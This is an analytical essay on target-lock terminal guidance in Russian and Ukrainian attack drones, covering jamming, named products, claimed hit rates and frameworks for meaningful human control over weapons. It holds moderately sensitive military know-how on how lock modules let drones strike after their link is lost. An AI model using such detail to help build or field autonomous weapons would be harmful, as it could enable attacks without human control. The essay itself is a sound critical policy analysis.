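# Terminal Guidance in Ukraine-War Drones and the Criteria for Human Control

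## Jamming, small attack drones and the idea of human control

Terminal guidance steers a weapon through the last part of its flight, from the moment it locks on to a target until impact. On the cheap attack drones of the Russia–Ukraine war, a computer smaller than a bar of soap can do this. The operator marks an object in the drone's camera picture, and software keeps that object in view and flies the drone into it. Both armies want the software mainly because the attack continues even after jamming has cut the radio connection between drone and operator. This also makes these drones a hard case for anyone who thinks humans should stay in control of weapons, because nobody can steer the drone or call it off in the final seconds.

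### The drones and their radio link

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft, usually with four rotors, that its operator steers using live video from its camera. In the attack role, it carries an explosive charge and destroys itself on the target. Most FPV drones had 7-inch propellers in 2022. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that larger models with 9- to 10-inch propellers, which carry more and fly further, have since taken over. Kateryna Bondar wrote the study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, after dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers. With other parts, the same frame can serve as a bomber, a scout or a radio relay, so you can't tell what an FPV drone can do from its frame alone.

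A loitering munition is an expendable flying weapon that can wait over an area before it dives on a target. The Russian Lancet, a small fixed-wing aircraft, is the best-known example in this war. Its maker designed it as a weapon from the start, whereas FPV drones developed from hobby racing parts. The distinction between the two categories has become less clear, and newer fixed-wing attack drones such as the Russian Molniya and the Ukrainian-flown Hornet do not fit neatly into either.

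An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio signals. Commands travel from the operator to the drone, and video travels back. A jammer is a transmitter that floods the frequencies in use with noise, and it succeeds when the noise at the receiver drowns the signal. For the command link the receiver sits on the drone, so what counts is the drone's distance from each transmitter. In open air, radio power falls with the square of distance, and with similar antennas the ratio of noise to signal at the drone is roughly

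$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_J}{P_O}\left(\frac{d_O}{d_J}\right)^2$$

where $P_J$ and $P_O$ are the transmitting powers of the jammer and the operator, and $d_J$ and $d_O$ are their distances from the drone. Take a truck that carries a jammer as strong as the operator's transmitter and stands 10 km away. Halfway there, noise and signal are equal. One kilometre short of the truck the noise is 81 times stronger than the signal, and at 100 metres it is almost 10,000 times stronger. Real radios tolerate a good deal of noise, but few tolerate that.

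The video receiver is with the operator, far from the truck's jammer, but the link still fails near the target because trees, buildings or folds in the ground block the signal as the drone descends. In a Pulitzer Center report, a soldier describes two Russians hiding in a pipe whom no radio-controlled drone could reach because the approach was too low. Satellite links have a similar weakness. The Hornet connects to its operator through a Starlink terminal, and the signal can drop out in a sharp manoeuvre or a steep dive, according to an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment in 24 Канал's news report *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026).

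Sometimes the link breaks much earlier. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites the head of a Ukrainian drone company who complained in the summer of 2024 that Russia had put its jammers along the front line instead of beside likely targets, so crews struggled to keep contact with their drones from launch. A target lock is little help then, because the operator has not yet seen anything to lock on to.

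Jakub Jajcay, who volunteered on a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025, complains in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that standard FPV drones are "highly susceptible" to jamming. A year later, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes the same problem as one that terminal guidance had largely solved, though the evidence for this is mixed.

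### Three answers to jamming

Engineers can counter jamming by building better radios. CSIS reports that Russian jamming crippled a fixed-frequency drone that the American manufacturer Skydio sent to Ukraine, whereas the German-made Vector, a reconnaissance drone, scans for a clear frequency and switches when the one in use is jammed. This approach keeps a human steering throughout the flight, but each improvement works only until the other side's jammers catch up.

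Fibre-optic drones do without radio. Each unreels a thin glass cable as it flies, which carries commands and video. Robert Tollast, a researcher at the London defence institute RUSI, points out that such a drone is immune to jamming and keeps its signal at long range and behind obstacles. The cable can tangle or break, so units often send two or three drones on one mission. Russia scaled the method up from mid-2024, and Ukraine followed. Vivdych (2026) reported in September, in *20% to 70%*, that fibre-optic models now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. This matters to the debate about control because it shows that onboard guidance is not the only way to overcome jamming. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, says in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms* that cable turned out to be far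 more effective than the AI alternative.

The remaining answer to jamming is onboard guidance, which lets the drone finish the attack after the link fails. Ukrainian firms sell the computer and software for this as a lock module that fits many airframes and sometimes includes its own camera. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* puts the price of one company's module at roughly $70 and compares the lock to the focus tracking on a decent camera. The human still picks the target, and the software then flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres, as Bondar explains in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*.

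Bondar reports in her study that the share of attacks reaching their target rose from 10–20% to 70–80%. If each drone has a probability *p* of hitting, a unit needs on average 1/*p* drones per target, which is five to ten at the old rate and fewer than two at the new one. This is close to what her interviewees reported. But the figures come from people who build, buy or fly these systems, and Bondar told The Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing is behind much of the talk about AI. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a developer with almost two years of testing experience called the technology "raw" in May 2025, and said that it had trouble with moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. Performance probably varies a great deal between modules, which would explain why the accounts differ even if both are honest.

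A representative of the Ukrainian firm Frontline Robotics told reporters in 2026 that, besides countering jamming, automatic functions let one operator handle several drones at once, which matters to the side with fewer soldiers. So there would still be demand for the software if jamming ended.

### From the Lancet to the summer of 2026

Russia has flown the Lancet against Ukrainian forces since 2022. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia added machine vision to the Lancet-3 in mid to late 2023. Within months there were reports of faults in the target lock. By then, some Ukrainian developers were testing target-lock modules on their own drones. In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, promised an equivalent to the Lancet-3, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision in March. The results were disappointing, and both armies turned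 to fibre-optic cable while the software matured. Reports of AI-guided Ukrainian drones in combat became more frequent again only in autumn 2024.

Sources disagree about when the technology became common. The Institute for the Study of War wrote in June 2025 that neither side had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale. Axe wrote in July 2026 that FPV drones got AI targeting on a large scale "beginning in 2025", and that longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. Both accounts can be right if the technology spread mostly in the second half of 2025. The two sources may also mean different things by "scale" and "AI".

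Reports of drones choosing their own targets date back to at least May 2025, when a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert described Russian drones, flying in groups of up to six, that reportedly detected, classified and selected targets with no operator to authorise the strike. Molniya drones reportedly did the same in a better-known strike in July 2026. In *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, Kakissis (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that by October President Volodymyr Zelensky was warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

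### How many drones, and how many with a lock

In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Figures for 2026 depend on who is counting, and what:

- In July Zakharchenko (2026), in *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production*, gave an expected Ukrainian output of 6 to 7 million FPV drones for the year.
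- Zelensky's figure that month was 10 million drones a year, with a target of 20 million, but he was speaking of drones in general (Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, has the statement).
- In late November Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated 8 to 9 million FPV drones for the year, leaving out bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors. His estimate appears in РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*.
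- For Russia, РБК-Україна cites the Ukrainian General Staff, which speaks of a plan for more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than the year before. Ukrainian intelligence data published by Bloomberg put the plan at 7.3 million.

The Russian numbers are one army's account of its enemy's plans, so they give little more than an order of magnitude. Ukraine's procurement data are at least consistent with what its politicians say. By October the defence ministry's purchasing agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as by the same point in 2025, and deliveries had grown almost 3.7-fold, according to Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*.

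Much less is known about how many of these drones have target lock. CSIS counted 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024, equal to about half of one percent of the nearly 2 million built that year. Bondar cautioned that the true total might be much higher, since she included only drones that definitely used AI guidance. She also estimated that the military wanted such guidance on at least half of its 2025 purchases, but nobody seems to have published a count that would show whether this happened. In August 2026 the regiment analyst quoted by 24 Канал said only that a significant share of modern Ukrainian drones has target lock.

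Even a small share of strikes finished by software after the link is lost would matter, because there are so many strikes. Ukraine's defence ministry claimed 200,218 successful drone strikes in June 2026, nearly double the January figure, The Kyiv Independent reported. One in twenty of those would be about 10,000 attacks in a month. That fraction is only an illustration; the real one could be several times larger or smaller, and the spread of fibre-optic cable lowers it.

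### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Military writers usually describe human control by where a person stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has approved. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, the weapon attacks by itself and nobody can intervene. The most common definition of an autonomous weapon system, from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, covers any system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It therefore includes weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with the human out of it.

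A locked FPV drone doesn't fit this scheme well. Suppose the operator locks the drone onto a truck and then loses the link. At 100 km/h, the drone takes about 4 to 36 seconds to fly the last 100 to 1,000 metres. A human was in the loop when the drone locked on, but during those seconds no human is even on the loop. CSIS says that Ukraine keeps a human in the loop, by which it means that operators can override the automatic functions. Most writers would call that *on* the loop, and an override needs a working link, which the lock module is designed to work without.

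Human approval of the target is also weak evidence of human control. The operator may have had only a few seconds and a poor picture from a cheap analogue camera. They may not know what the software does when a targeted truck drives behind a barn, or when a second truck pulls up beside it. An operator who approves a target under those conditions is in the loop, but it is hard to say that they meaningfully control the outcome.

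Losing the power to intervene does not by itself mean losing control. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell, yet hardly anyone calls a howitzer an autonomous weapon. Defenders of terminal guidance use this comparison with good reason, but it is imperfect because a shell's path depends on the aim and physics, while a lock module re-estimates the target's position in every video frame and can get it wrong. How much that difference matters depends on how reliably the software tracks the object the operator chose, and on whether the operator had good grounds to expect that reliability.

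Governments, the Red Cross and others have tried to break *meaningful* human control down into control criteria, which are checkable conditions that a weapon and its use must meet. Most of the worked examples are legacy systems such as the Phalanx ship-defence gun, the British Brimstone missile and Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that homes in on radar signals. Each has a manufacturer, a manual and a design that stays the same long enough to be tested. Lock modules, however, move from one airframe to another, and their makers retrain the software on new footage as the front changes, so two drones that look identical may behave differently, and the differences may change from month to month. It is unclear whether criteria developed around stable, documented weapons can be used to assess such software at all.

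## How a target-lock module flies the last stretch

To judge whether a human controls a locked drone, you need to know which choices the pilot makes during the attack and which the software takes over. The most useful public description is CSIS's account of VGI-9, which drone manufacturers called one of the most widely used targeting systems in Ukraine. Other sources provide details it omits.

### One attack, step by step

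The pilot decides to launch. On VGI-9, the pilot must also enter a PIN code before each mission to switch on the targeting function. The PIN is meant to stop Russian troops from using the lock on a captured drone, but it also means that a person has enabled the lock for each flight.

The pilot then flies to the area by hand, watching live video. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. There may be nobody steering during that time, but the drone isn't attacking anything.

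The pilot also has to search for the target, and VGI-9 helps only by enlarging part of the picture in a corner of the screen. Some newer software draws a box around anything it classifies as a possible target. Radio Svoboda headed an October 2026 report on the Ukrainian army's use of AI with an enthusiastic remark that the AI may box a target from a kilometre away before you even see it. A pilot who approves a box around something they can't make out is trusting the software to have identified it correctly.

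An operator can mark a target, lock on and hand control to the software in one action or in separate steps. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of lock modules, showed CSIS a drone's video in which the pilot found a moving truck and flipped one switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took over the flying. Dmitry Kuzyakin, who heads a Russian drone developer, described a more gradual procedure in remarks that www1.ru (2024) reported. The operator fixes a frame on the enemy, signals the drone to hold that target, and only then switches it to homing. In principle, this gives the operator a moment to check that the frame is on the right target.

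It is hard to find out how long pilots take to confirm a target, but there is one recording. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video from a Ukrainian drone that Russian forces reportedly intercepted. The link drops out several times early on. At 56 seconds the screen shows the drone waiting for target confirmation, and by 1:02 the message has changed from "Aim" to "Attacking". This pilot confirmed within about six seconds of the prompt, though they may have been watching the target for longer.

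Neither the pilot nor the software controls when the link fails. If it fails before lock, the attack will probably fail too. While the link holds after lock, a VGI-9 pilot can still nudge the drone with the control stick, for instance towards a particular part of a tank. Once the link fails, the software makes every correction.

During the approach, the software repeatedly estimates the target's position and steers towards it. In The Fourth Law's module, one algorithm tracks the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps updating the target's outline. Nobody confirms the target a second time at impact. The pilot's video feed has often broken up by then, so another drone may be needed to see what happened, as in an early clip examined in TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability*.

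In this sequence, the human chooses the object and the software works out where it is. People disagree about whether the lock itself counts as selecting a target, but the answer depends partly on the software's capabilities, which vary.

### Four functions that reports run together

"AI targeting" can mean at least four things. A module may do only one of them or all four.

The simplest function is an autopilot that holds the drone's last course when the link breaks. It needs no machine learning or image of the target, and it works if the target stays still and the pilot aimed well. TWZ reviewed two early Ukrainian clips that the activist Serhii Sternenko had presented as drones hitting targets "almost independently". It found the claims overblown because both targets were stationary and an autopilot holding its course could have produced the same result. This function is the least troubling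 for human control because the drone, like a shell, goes where the pilot aimed it.

"Cruise mode" can mean different things in different modules. VGI-9's cruise mode holds height, speed and direction. Mezha's *Ukrainian Dwarf Engineering presented a universal auto-guidance module for FPV drones* describes another Ukrainian module, whose cruise mode flies the drone to a point the pilot sets.

Target lock, as most people use the term, means that the software stores the part of the picture the pilot marked and looks for the closest match in each new frame. The Institute for the Study of War describes this as memorising an image of the target, and says such drones can follow a moving target but cannot tell targets apart by themselves. Machine learning can help with the matching, but older methods also work. The Kyiv Independent reported that the lock on Ukrainian FPV drones had relied on fairly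 simple machine vision for over a year.

A patch tracker doesn't identify what the patch shows. It will follow a truck, an ambulance or a haystack equally well, so the pilot alone is responsible for choosing the target. Its weakness is that the patch changes when the target drives into shadow or grows in the picture as the drone gets closer. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law's founder, says in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* that other systems lock onto a group of pixels with no guarantee that it will stay near the middle of the vehicle. He says his company's system tracks the vehicle's boundaries and flies the drone into the middle.

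Recognising a class of object needs machine learning, at least with ordinary camera pictures of a battlefield. Developers train a neural network on many example images until it can label new ones. CSIS describes a Ukrainian module called ZIR whose software recognises infantry, trucks, artillery and tanks, but also civilian cars and minivans, and says it detects and locks on to targets automatically from 1 km. A module can use recognition just to suggest targets or to keep tracking a truck that the pilot has marked. But a camera-guided drone needs something like recognition to pick a target out of a scene by itself.

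Bondar told The Kyiv Independent that Ukraine's huge stock of drone footage comes mostly from cheap analogue cameras. Software trained on it can tell a tank from a person, she said, but cannot reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Sources disagree about range. CSIS gives an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions. That is far more than the developer who called the technology "raw" thought possible, perhaps because the two had different cameras in mind.

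The remaining function is finding a lost object again, such as a truck that passes behind a line of trees and comes out the other side. A basic version without machine learning predicts where the truck should reappear and looks there for the image patch it was tracking. This often fails if the truck comes out at a different angle or in different light, where neural networks have a clear advantage. The Kyiv Independent lists the ability to recognise a target through shadows and treelines among the biggest changes in Azhnyuk's software.

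This function is the easiest of the four to overlook in a discussion of human control. If two similar trucks come out from behind the trees, the software determines which one the drone hits. The pilot approved one truck and, without a link, cannot tell whether the drone is still following it.

Translation adds to the confusion. In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, announced a large trial of lock modules. The English text of the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* calls the technology "automatic guidance". LB.ua's article on the same trial, *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026), calls it "automatic re-targeting", which sounds as if the drones switch from one target to another. The usual Ukrainian word, *донаведення*, means roughly guiding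 something the rest of the way.

### Three products and their makers' claims

The ministry says that Ukrainian units use more than 70 systems with AI or machine vision to strike targets, and LB.ua reports that Brave1's online market offers 46 AI products. The three below are only a sample. Almost all the figures in the table originally came from the makers, and I did not choose any of them for their reliability.

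| | TFL-1 | Skynode S | Kaysant FPV drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | The Fourth Law, Ukraine | Auterion, US and Switzerland | Kaysant, Russia |
| What the buyer gets | Camera, small computer and software | Computer, flight controller and software | Complete drone with warhead |
| Price | $50–100 | Mid-three-digit dollar sum (2024) | No figure given |
| Lock range | 400–500 m | Up to 1 km | 500 m |
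| What the human does | Finds the target and flips a switch | Designates the target on the video | Not spelled out |

Azhnyuk founded The Fourth Law near the end of 2023. He said thousands of its modules were at the front by July 2025. Pilots of Ukraine's 58th Brigade had been flying with TFL-1 since March 2025, according to Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025).

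A product name such as TFL-1 is a poor guide to how much control the human keeps. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* lists one mode for manual tracking, one for AI targeting and one with a neural network tuned for armoured vehicles, so two pilots with the same module may be handing over different tasks. Terminal guidance is the first of five stages on its maker's roadmap, and Tech.eu gives the third as "target detection and engagement". DroneXL (2026), reporting on TFL-1 in a drone called the Kolibri, places that product at the first stage, where a human finds the target and commits the strike, and the machine flies only the last stretch.

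"We’re not picking targets autonomously," Auterion's founder, Lorenz Meier, says in Breaking Defense's *Skynode S*, because that would raise "a whole new set of ethical considerations". A human designates the target, and everything after that is automatic. According to The Decoder, Meier compares this to the Javelin, an American anti-tank missile that also homes by itself on a target its operator has specified. Yet when Auterion (2025) announced a delivery of 33,000 kits to Ukraine, it promised in its press release to turn manually flown drones into "autonomous weapons systems capable of AI-driven targeting".

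The two descriptions can't both be right if their words have their usual meanings. Meier's is more specific, and it agrees with what an Auterion representative told Janes a year later. According to the representative, the operator designates a target with the onboard camera, and the drone locks on and flies itself into it (Rozouvan, 2026, *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*). The press release was probably written to sell the product, but the conflict shows that calling a drone "autonomous", or denying that it is, isn't reliable evidence of what it does.

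The module's exact price is also uncertain. Auterion (2024) compared it to that of a smartphone. The Pentagon contract for the 33,000 kits was worth $50 million, or about $1,500 per kit, but it may have covered more than hardware. The number of modules supplied keeps growing. In July 2026, Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall began delivering 50,000 Shrike FPV drones equipped with Skynode S. The German government is paying for the drones.

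The evidence for the Kaysant drone is thinner. According to EurAsian Times, its makers told the Russian state news agency TASS that it did well in combat trials, locks on at 500 metres and pursues the target even if communications fail. No independent test supports these claims. The general pattern, in which the operator chooses the target and the drone flies the rest of the way, is easier to believe because sources on both sides describe it. A Russian soldier says in www1.ru's *Innovative kamikaze drones with automatic target acquisition developed for the Russian military* (2025) that the operator aims and captures the target, then the drone does everything itself. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones hammer Russian supply lines* (2026) describes the same division of work on the Geran, a much larger Russian attack drone, where the operator picks out a truck or a locomotive from about a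 kilometre away.

### What the lock does to the hit rate

Bondar's interviews are the source for the rise in success rates from 10–20% to 70–80% that CSIS reported, and for the fall from eight or nine drones per target to one or two. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the success rates were correct. Their agreement is some evidence, since front-line users have less reason to exaggerate than sellers do, but it is weaker than an actual count because they may all have been repeating a number in general circulation.

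The size of the improvement also depends on the pilot's skill. Operators told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10–15% of the time, but that very skilled pilots reach 30–50%. A rise to 75% is more than a sevenfold increase for a pilot who starts at 10%, but an increase of only half for one who starts at 50%. If units gave the first modules to their best crews, part of the improvement came from the crews' skill rather than the module.

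A further problem is where the counting starts. For a drone that has to lock on before it can hit,

$$P(\text{hit per launch}) = P(\text{lock}) \times P(\text{hit after lock})$$

Suppose six in ten drones get close enough to lock on, and eight in ten of those hit. The success rate is then 80% of the drones that lock on, but 48% of all those launched. CSIS's phrase "target engagement success rate" could mean either. "Hit" is also imprecise. Operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it is likely to strike a tank or trench, though not necessarily at a weak point, and a tank may survive.

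The makers' figures resemble those of CSIS, but they are weaker evidence. Azhnyuk cites a rise from 20% to 80%, based on preliminary results from one brigade. Auterion claimed in 2024 that Skynode S raised success from 20% to over 90%. It mentioned hundreds of test flights and front-line use but did not publish the results.

The September 2026 trial is more useful because seven companies faced the same task. Each drone had to fly 2 km, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for procurement.

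This is a real test with a public pass mark, though not a demanding one. If a module hits with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = p^2(3 - 2p)$$

A module that hits half the time therefore has an even chance of passing. A 70% hit rate gives a 78% chance of passing, and an 80% hit rate gives a 90% chance, so on average between five and six of seven such modules would pass, or slightly more. The result fits the CSIS figures. But if all seven modules hit only 60% of the time, six or more would still pass in nearly one trial out of four. The ministry's description mentions no jamming, decoys or other vehicles nearby, so the result is mainly evidence of how often the modules hit after lock in fairly clean conditions.

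It is also unclear who found the vehicle. The ministry says the drone had to "detect and acquire" it, and LB.ua writes that the drone had to acquire it "independently". That could mean the software picked the vehicle out of the scene, or only that it locked onto a vehicle the pilot had marked. The ministry adds that a human still makes the decision to strike, which is compatible with both readings.

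The ministry also said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of 2026. It gave no starting number, and the count of hits rises when units fly more of these drones, even if each drone is no more accurate. Total Ukrainian drone strikes nearly doubled between January and June by the ministry's count, so AI guidance does seem to account for a larger share. Nobody appears to have published a 2026 hit rate per drone launched.

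Even at a 70–80% success rate, two or three attacks in ten fail, and none of these sources breaks the failures down by type. A failure can mean that the drone lost its target and crashed in an empty field or that it followed the wrong car.

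## The human control criteria and the weapons they were written for

A locked drone can follow the wrong car and hit something nobody chose, even though a pilot approved a target. Campaigners, lawyers and philosophers have spent more than a decade trying to say what is missing in cases like this. They agree that a person's approval isn't enough but disagree about what else is needed, partly because they started from different worries.

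### What each framework requires

Article 36, a British campaign group, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, developed the idea with the political scientist Heather Roff. Their 2016 paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them to, without clearly understanding what is going on, doesn't control the weapon in any real sense. So some human control is necessary and it has to be substantial, and the word "meaningful" only marks that threshold.

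In a background paper for the same UN meeting, Article 36 (2016) proposed four elements of such control:

- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology. People can expect it to respond in certain ways, it seldom fails and does no unwanted harm when it does, and its users can understand how it works.
- Accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. This includes the target profile, which is the set of sensor features that the weapon treats as a target.
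- Timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention.
- Accountability, both for the commander and for the wider system that produces and maintains the weapon.

The group's most useful argument concerns area and time. In any given environment, a weapon that operates alone over a larger area or for longer is less predictable, because people and objects come and go and the commander's aims may change. Article 36 gives no formula, but a simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose vehicles turn up unexpectedly and at random, on average $\lambda$ per square kilometre per minute. If a weapon operates alone over an area $A$ for a time $t$, the chance that at least one turns up is

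$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda A t}$$

If newcomers arrive at a rate of $\lambda = 0.1$ per square kilometre per minute, a locked drone that crosses a strip of 0.1 square kilometres in 36 seconds has a 0.6% chance of meeting one. A weapon that searches 10 square kilometres for ten minutes is almost certain to meet one. Terminal guidance appears low-risk by this measure, but the model doesn't account for the tracker switching to the wrong object.

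Article 36 also feared that autonomy would stretch the meaning of "attack" until a single human judgement covered a whole operation. The law of war puts its duties on the people who plan or decide upon an attack. One attack may include several strikes, but the law doesn't fix how many, or over how wide an area. This leaves it unclear whether a commander who may send a weapon after a group of armoured vehicles in one field may also send it after the same group scattered over a district the commander knows little about. Article 36 admitted that its four elements don't set a limit.

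*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) treated control more like risk management. It was written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In SIPRI's summary, three types of control measure reduce the unpredictability that autonomy introduces, or compensate for it. Controls on the weapon's parameters restrict its targets and tasks, how long and where it operates, and how much damage it does, and include ways to deactivate it or make it fail safely. Controls on the environment mean that a commander uses the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeps them out while it is in use. Controls on human–machine interaction allow the user to supervise the weapon and step in.

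One type of control can partly make up for another. A crew that cannot supervise its weapon can set a tighter time limit, and a warship far from shipping can accept a wider search area. After link loss, nobody supervises a locked drone, so any control that remains must come from its parameters and surroundings.

The ICRC went further the following year. With an autonomous weapon, ICRC (2021) objected, the user "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", nor exactly when and where the weapon will apply force. It recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and also ban any that target human beings. It wanted limits on all the others:

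- on the types of target, for instance only objects that are military by nature;
- on the duration, area and scale of use;
- on the situations of use, for instance only where no civilians are present;
- on human–machine interaction, so that people can supervise the weapon effectively and intervene or deactivate it in time.

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study international security, focus more on what operators can do in practice. They separate a situational dimension of control (the limits people set on where, when and against what a weapon is used) from a decision-making dimension (the quality of human judgement over a particular target). A commander can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, strict limits on area and time provide some control even if the operator has no chance to think, and a thoughtful operator may be working with hardly any limits.

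In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air-defence systems, Bode and Watts concluded that operators need to understand how the system makes targeting decisions and what its known weaknesses are. Operators also need to understand the situation around them and be able to question the system's output instead of over-trusting it. The evidence came partly from accidents, including those in Iraq in 2003, when crews of the American Patriot system shot down a British and an American aircraft. Bode and Watts later applied their approach to loitering munitions, including the Lancet.

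The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed the most abstract framework, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It has two necessary conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant people's moral reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a pilot locks onto a truck and, at 200 metres, a red cross comes into view on its side. The pilot would want to stop, but a patch tracker doesn't identify what it is following, so it flies on. The system fails the tracking condition even though the pilot was in the loop when the drone locked on.

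Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. The condition isn't met if a programmer has the knowledge but a pilot takes the blame.

These frameworks can lead to different judgements of the same design, such as a lock module that recognises the red cross and breaks off the attack without asking anyone. The module does better on tracking, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have a reason to count it as more controlled, provided that tracing also holds. Article 36 would give it much less credit. The group argues that machines don't apply legal rules but run a process whose results a commander has to anticipate, and that programming legal judgement into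 a weapon means humans have given up a task the law assigns to them. Both positions can support fitting the feature as an extra safeguard, but they conflict once an army uses it as a reason to check its targets less carefully.

### A weapon that stays the same

None of these lists requires the weapon to stay the same from month to month. The weapons people usually had in mind hardly needed such a condition. Harpy dives only on radar transmitters that match its stored library. Phalanx picks out incoming missiles by their speed and course, while its crew watches and can stop it. Brimstone can compare radar echoes with the stored features of armoured vehicles, and its crew can restrict the area it searches. Manufacturers modify such weapons in numbered versions, with tests in between. Someone can write down the target profile, and the description will probably still be accurate next year.

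Much of the checking depends on a weapon's design staying the same. Engineers measure reliability by firing a weapon many times and counting the results, which apply to the next weapon only if it is like the ones they tested. Giving users accurate information about the technology requires a manual, and the weapon has to keep matching it. Bode and Watts's demand that operators know the system's weaknesses presupposes a trained crew, and those weaknesses must not change during the weeks of training. Tracing is also easier when a manufacturer keeps a design file with names in it.

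Diplomats have worked with much the same picture. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems has discussed rules in Geneva under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that states should test these weapons in realistic simulations, train and instruct operators, and provide understandable interfaces. The draft does anticipate change, and calls for a review of modifications that significantly affect targeting. It also says that a system should not be able to significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This safeguard doesn't cover the most common way lock modules change, which is that a Ukrainian developer retrains a module on recent footage and sends out the new version, because the developer's work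 is itself human intervention.

A weapon with a stable design can still be poorly controlled. Patriot had a manufacturer, a manual and trained crews in 2003, and it still contributed to the deaths of allied airmen. Article 36 says that predictability depends less on the technology alone than on how it interacts with a specific environment. A missile tested in a desert may behave strangely in a town even if its code has not changed. A module that changes every month may also improve every month, for example because its developers have fixed a fault that sent drones after the wrong car. The main benefit of a stable design is that evidence about how it behaves stays valid for longer, so the frameworks could address how much evidence was enough without also addressing how soon it would expire.

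### Five questions

The frameworks overlap so much that running each one in full on every drone would mean asking the same thing several times over. Most of what they require fits into five questions:

1. *Who selects the target?* The answer is "a person" only if somebody knew which object the drone would attack and had good grounds for attacking it. Clicking on a box that the software has drawn may not be enough, for the reason Roff and Moyes gave about the fire button.
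2. *What limits bind the attack?* These are limits on the type of target, the area, the time, the number of strikes and the damage. For a drone that may lose its link, a limit has to hold without the operator's help.
3. *Can anyone stop it?* Somebody needs a working way to break off the attack, as well as enough time and a good enough picture to know that they should.
4. *Can the user predict it?* The person who commits the drone should know what it will do in the situations it is likely to meet, including how it is likely to fail.
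5. *Can it be traced to a responsible person?* Somebody must have understood what the drone could do and that they would have to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition stops there, but for a checkable criterion an investigator must also be able to find that person afterwards.

Answering "no" to one of these questions does not settle whether a human controls the weapon. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, for example, but it does well on the other four. For a drone locked onto its target, the answers may also differ between two attacks by the same pilot, one on a lone tank in a field and one on a van in a village street.

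The most serious omission from the five questions is probably the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which isn't based on how much control the user has. A drone that chases a single soldier might do well on all five questions, and the ICRC would still want it prohibited if it counted as an autonomous weapon. This is not a marginal case, because FPV pilots routinely hunt individual soldiers.

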